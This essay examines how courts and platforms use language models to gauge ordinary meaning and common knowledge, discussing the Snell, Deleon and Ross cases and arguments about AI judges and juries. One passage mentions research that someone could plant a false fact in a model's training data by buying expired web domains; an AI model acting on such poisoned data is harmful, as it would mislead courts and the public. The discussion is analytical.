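On the second forum, about four in five flagged comments would break no rules, so a moderator should review them before removing any. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but their precision would still fall as rule-breaking became rarer.

Overall scores like these also combine explicit rules with vague ones. A model can apply "No links to online shops" from the wording almost alone. "Be civil" requires more context, because a forum for political arguments and one for grieving parents may both have that rule but apply very different standards. Without that context, a model has to use a general standard of civility, which may fit neither forum.

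Moderators could give the model examples of comments they have allowed and removed. Similar examples helped language models acting as judges recognize privacy leaks. But the model would then learn the moderators' idea of civility, which other members might not share, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

### Landscaping and physical restraint

American courts usually give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, which depends on how people generally understand them. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that language models might help courts determine that meaning.

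Newsom first did so in the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). A child had been hurt on a trampoline that James Snell had installed in the ground, and Snell wanted his insurer to defend him against the lawsuit. The parties disagreed about whether the work was "landscaping", a term the policy didn't define. Newsom found that dictionaries didn't settle the question. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why.

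One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition covered practical as well as decorative work, including paths and fences. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it could be. Google's Bard answered that it depended on the definition and that there was no right or wrong answer.

These answers had no effect on the result. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he didn't install recreational equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so the court ruled against him without deciding what "landscaping" meant.

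Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, are cheap to use and allow a judge to publish every question and answer. By contrast, judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. Newsom acknowledged that models may underrepresent people who write little online, and he noted that ChatGPT's answer about "toboggan" included only the sled, although the word can mean a knitted cap in parts of the South.

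The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy objected that OpenAI has not shown whose language its training data represent, and that even representative data would not settle the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in the case. Newsom thought it almost inconceivable that a litigant could secretly add enough text to a model's training data to change its answers. But at a panel that Harvard Law School reported on, the researcher Carissa Chen cited work suggesting that someone could plant a false fact by buying expired web domains for as little as $60.

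The answers in *Snell* also went out of date quickly. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the decision. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman repeated Newsom's questions in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* and found that even the direction of the answers changed as Google upgraded its models. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* reports that by April 2025 a newer version of ChatGPT was also less definite and began its answer by saying that it depended on the context.

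Newsom tried a larger test in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter, apparently without touching him. Sentencing guidelines recommended a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently described physical force, devices or barriers. He concluded that they shared a "common core", which required tangible force.

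The answers again did not affect the outcome, because all three judges followed the court's earlier decisions, under which a robber physically restrains people by leaving them no alternative but to comply. All three also thought those decisions were wrong, and the other two judges had reached that view with dictionaries and other traditional methods.

Newsom found the small differences between the answers reassuring, because people stopped in the street would also phrase their definitions differently. But these were differences in wording, and people who agree on a definition may still disagree about whether it fits a cashier held at gunpoint. One of the judges counted at least five federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun, and five that take a broader view, including the Eleventh Circuit.

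Newsom asked for a definition rather than a ruling on the robbery because he thinks judges should apply the meaning to the facts themselves. His approach therefore doesn't test how well models apply a definition to facts, the step where people may disagree most.

Researchers can look for uncertainty in the probabilities a model assigns to different answers. Scher (2025) used this approach in *The Risks of Generative Interpretation* to test whether GPT-4 Turbo could detect ambiguity in eight federal appeals cases. However, a model's 70% probability for "yes" doesn't mean that 70% of people would say yes.

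### A dog in a hot car

The next case concerned common knowledge. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F. She returned about an hour and twenty minutes later, after firefighters had freed the dog. A judge sitting without a jury convicted her of animal cruelty.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the conviction 2–1. Prosecutors had not proved how hot the car was or that Cinnamon had shown signs of suffering, and the majority held that common knowledge could not substitute for that evidence.

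In his dissent, Judge Joshua Deahl used ChatGPT to check his view of what is common knowledge. He asked it about Cinnamon's situation and about an older case in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd in the cold. The majority responded with a question based on a third case, in which the court had found too little evidence that a used car was worth at least $1,000, and Deahl then asked two more.

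| Asked by | Question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F with the windows down a few inches? | Yes, very harmful |
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It depends on several factors |
| Majority | What was a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
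| Deahl | Was such a car worth more than $1,000, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Probably, but it depends on condition, mileage and other factors |
| Deahl | Does leaving the dog in the hot car create a strong likelihood of harm, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Yes |

The majority pointed out that ChatGPT seemed sure of something the court had found unproven. When Deahl reworded the question, ChatGPT gave an answer that fit the earlier decision. He thought this confirmed his view, but it also shows how each side could get an answer that helped its case by choosing the question.

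None of the questions to ChatGPT included the facts the judges disagreed about. The majority thought the car was in the shade, while Deahl thought it was mostly in the sun. An animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" after her rescue, but Deahl pointed out that the dog had spent less than half of Ross's absence in the car. ChatGPT therefore answered about dogs in hot cars generally, whereas the majority required proof about Cinnamon on that occasion.

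The questions also asked what is true rather than what people know. Deahl acknowledged that ChatGPT could tell him that the forty-first element is niobium, which is hardly common knowledge, and argued only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. A more relevant question would have been what percentage of adults know that a car with slightly open windows can become dangerous for a dog. Models have often been fairly good at estimating what people think on average, though nobody has tested them on this question.

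Researchers at the University of Melbourne later repeated Deahl's questions. ChatGPT agreed with him that its answer about the hot car met the criminal standard of proof. Claude answered that leaving the dog was harmful or potentially harmful in both cases, but that neither conclusion met the standard.

Deahl described his use of ChatGPT as "color commentary", and the majority shared his doubts that it was a good guide to common knowledge. The third judge, John Howard, joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of both colleagues' use of ChatGPT because neither had delegated the decision to it. He was more worried that judges might reveal confidential information by giving a chatbot their drafts or the parties' documents.

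### Less visible uses

Nielsen and colleagues note that openly disclosed examples like these are hard to find. Lawyers are still debating the practice. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, published in Colorado Lawyer in August 2026, examines whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies and discusses *Snell* as the case that raised the issue.

Undisclosed use is probably much more common. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner cited surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* These uses may not involve judging what ordinary people would think or do. Posner also mentioned an AI arbitration platform developed by the American Arbitration Association, and suggested that AI might first become widely used in private disputes outside the courts.

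### Predictions and reasons

Relying on a model might be wrong even if it always predicted the right decision. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts judges' opinions word for word from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can only explain that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. Tom wanted to know why he *ought* to pay, and a correlation is the wrong kind of answer. A human judge who told him that hungry judges give harsher sentences wouldn't be answering his question either.

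Afrouzi argues that AI judges would have the same defect, however accurate they became, because they too work by correlation. A language model can write an opinion full of legal reasons, but Posner doubts that those reasons explain its decision. He says that human judges' published reasons also often differ from how they actually decided.

A critic could also question Afrouzi's assumption that a system that works by correlation can't respond to reasons. A neuroscientist could describe a judge's brain entirely in terms of cells and signals, but it wouldn't follow that the judge had no reasons. It is disputed whether something similar is true of language models.

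For community-standards tests, one can draw a simpler reply from Afrouzi's own argument. He accepts that the monster could replace an economist who predicts markets, because those predictions rest on causes and correlations anyway. What the average Californian finds offensive is also a matter of fact, so a prediction can be good evidence of it. But someone has to explain why that fact should decide whether a bookseller is guilty, and Afrouzi's objection still applies to that step. It also applies fully to reasonable-person tests if reasonableness is understood normatively.

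Another argument for having humans give reasons does not depend on how models work. The University of Melbourne quotes Justice Robert Beech-Jones of Australia's High Court, who says judges give reasons partly so that the losing side knows it was heard. A prediction does not give the losing side that assurance, even if it is correct.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber defends the opposite view for textualists, who want judges to follow the ordinary meaning of legal texts. He argues that textualism's real goal is predictability. He imagines a new country where a single model decides every case. Citizens can ask it in advance whether an act is legal, and it will always rule the same way later. He concludes that a textualist should consider this a utopia.

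The argument assumes a perfect model and accounts poorly for changing standards. A model that never changed would fall behind those standards, but if developers updated it, a citizen who had relied on last year's answer could lose in court. Keeping old answers binding would protect that citizen, but two people could then be judged by different standards for the same act on the same day.

### Who sits on the jury

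Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, so a verdict's authority must come from something other than stated reasons. On one view, it comes from the jurors themselves, who belong to the community, hear the evidence, argue with one another and live under the same law as the defendant. On that view, even a perfect prediction of what twelve jurors would decide could not replace their verdict, just as an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election.

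Nielsen and colleagues quote a similar point from James Grimmelmann and his coauthors, that a judge's opinion has authority partly because of the social practices around it, not just because it reads like a judge's work. Posner applies the idea to cases so close that they could go either way, where he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

This objection is strongest where the law guarantees a jury, as in a criminal obscenity trial. It is weaker where the community would not have decided anyway. A single judge convicted Ross, and three more judges then debated what counts as common knowledge. On a platform, a paid reviewer may decide what millions of users can see. Replacing these judges and reviewers with a model raises other problems, but it doesn't take a decision away from a jury.

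### A check on a judge's intuition

A more modest proposal is for judges to make the decision but use a model to check their impression of what people think. Newsom and Deahl both used models in roughly this way, and Arbel proposes something similar.

Such a check is useful only if the model and the judge make different mistakes. Suppose a judge and a model each correctly guess the majority view in 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 32 cases, including 16 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. If the model also gets half of those 20 wrong, they will disagree in only 20 cases, including 10 of the judge's errors. Some overlap is likely, because judges are richer and more often white than the public, and models' ratings of offensive language are closest to those of white and college-educated people.

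The check also requires a judge who is willing to change their mind. *Snell* is the most encouraging example, because ChatGPT's answer conflicted with Newsom's reaction to the photographs and he took it seriously. In the other two cases, the answers matched what the judge who asked already thought.

Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, who decided cases first and then had a model write the justification. Because the model's arguments always supported the decision, the judges could easily overlook errors in them. The researchers also suspect that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases, when judges are least sure of themselves and the model may be most likely to fail. In those cases, even a bad answer can influence a judge's thinking.

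A judge could reduce these risks by writing down an estimate of public opinion before consulting a model. The judge could then ask several models what share of people would agree, vary the wording and publish all the answers. Free software makes this fairly easy. Nielsen and colleagues recommend ChainForge, which sends many versions of a question to several models and saves the results.

Chen suggests that agreement across models and wordings may identify the easy cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle. Disagreement would at least show a judge that the answer depends on the model or on how the question is worded. Agreement is less informative because models often make the same mistakes.

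### What field reports can and cannot show

Real disputes can reveal problems that an experiment might miss. Judges who disagreed with a model's answer about a dog had a reason to look for a counterexample, and they tested the answer by asking about a used Dodge, which few researchers would have thought to do. Field reports also show how much weight an institution gave to a model's answer, which an experiment with invented cases can't show.

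However, published uses are not a random sample of all uses. Judges who disclose their questions may be unusually careful, or may do so because the answers didn't affect the outcome. Nielsen and colleagues examined 20 recent filings before California judges who require lawyers to disclose AI use, and none disclosed any. The lawyers may not have used AI, but the researchers suspect that some avoid disclosure because they fear looking careless.

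Field reports also rarely show whether a model correctly judged what ordinary people think. Platforms mostly compare a model's decisions with those of their own staff or moderators. Judges Newsom and Deahl compared models' answers with dictionaries, precedents and their own impressions, and neither had a survey of the public on the question he asked.

Newsom dismissed such surveys as "wildly impractical" for courts. But according to the University of Melbourne, Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested polling 100 ordinary English speakers about the meaning of a text. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether most people would call Snell's trampoline landscaping, unless they are almost evenly divided. If they are, no single answer from a chatbot would describe their view.
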